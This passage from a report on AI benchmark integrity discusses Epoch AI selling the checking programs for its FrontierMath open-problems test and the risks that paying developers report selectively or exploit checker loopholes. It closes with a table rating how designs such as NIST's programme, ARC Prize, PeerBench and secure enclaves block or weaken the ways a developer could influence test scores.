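Developers can still buy access to the checking programs, which Epoch AI sells to help pay for the mathematicians' work. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes and use the results to guide development. Unlimited checking matters less here than on an ordinary test, because any real solution is a discovery however many attempts it took. But a buyer could announce its successes without saying how often it failed, which would make comparisons with other companies less reliable.

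A buyer could also search for a loophole that lets a worthless answer pass. Epoch AI tests its programs on similar problems with known solutions, and the mathematician's confirmation also helps catch false passes. Epoch AI could reduce the buyer's remaining advantage by checking a fixed number of attempts from every developer for free and publishing how many each one used.

### Which routes each design closes

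The table compares how the designs address each route by which a developer that funds or takes a test could influence its score. "Blocks" means a developer acting alone can't use the route, "weakens" means the route becomes less useful or easier to detect, and "open" means the design doesn't address it. The marks are judgements based on the published rules and plans. They assume that the developer didn't supply the dataset for NIST's test and that the enclave's hardware is secure.

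| Design | Choice of problems | Contamination | Development signal | Test conditions | Undisclosed ties | Selective reporting | Disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's programme | Blocks | Blocks | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Blocks | Blocks |
| ARC Prize, semi-private tasks | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Blocks | Weakens | Blocks |
| MLCommons, official test | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
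| Proposed clearinghouse | Weakens | Open | Open | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
| PeerBench | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Open | Open | Blocks | Weakens |
| Published hashes | Weakens | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Weakens |
| Secure enclave | Open | Blocks | Weakens | Weakens | Open | Open | Weakens |
| Retiring problems | Open | Weakens | Weakens | Open | Open | Open | Weakens |
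| FrontierMath: Open Problems | Weakens | Blocks | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens |
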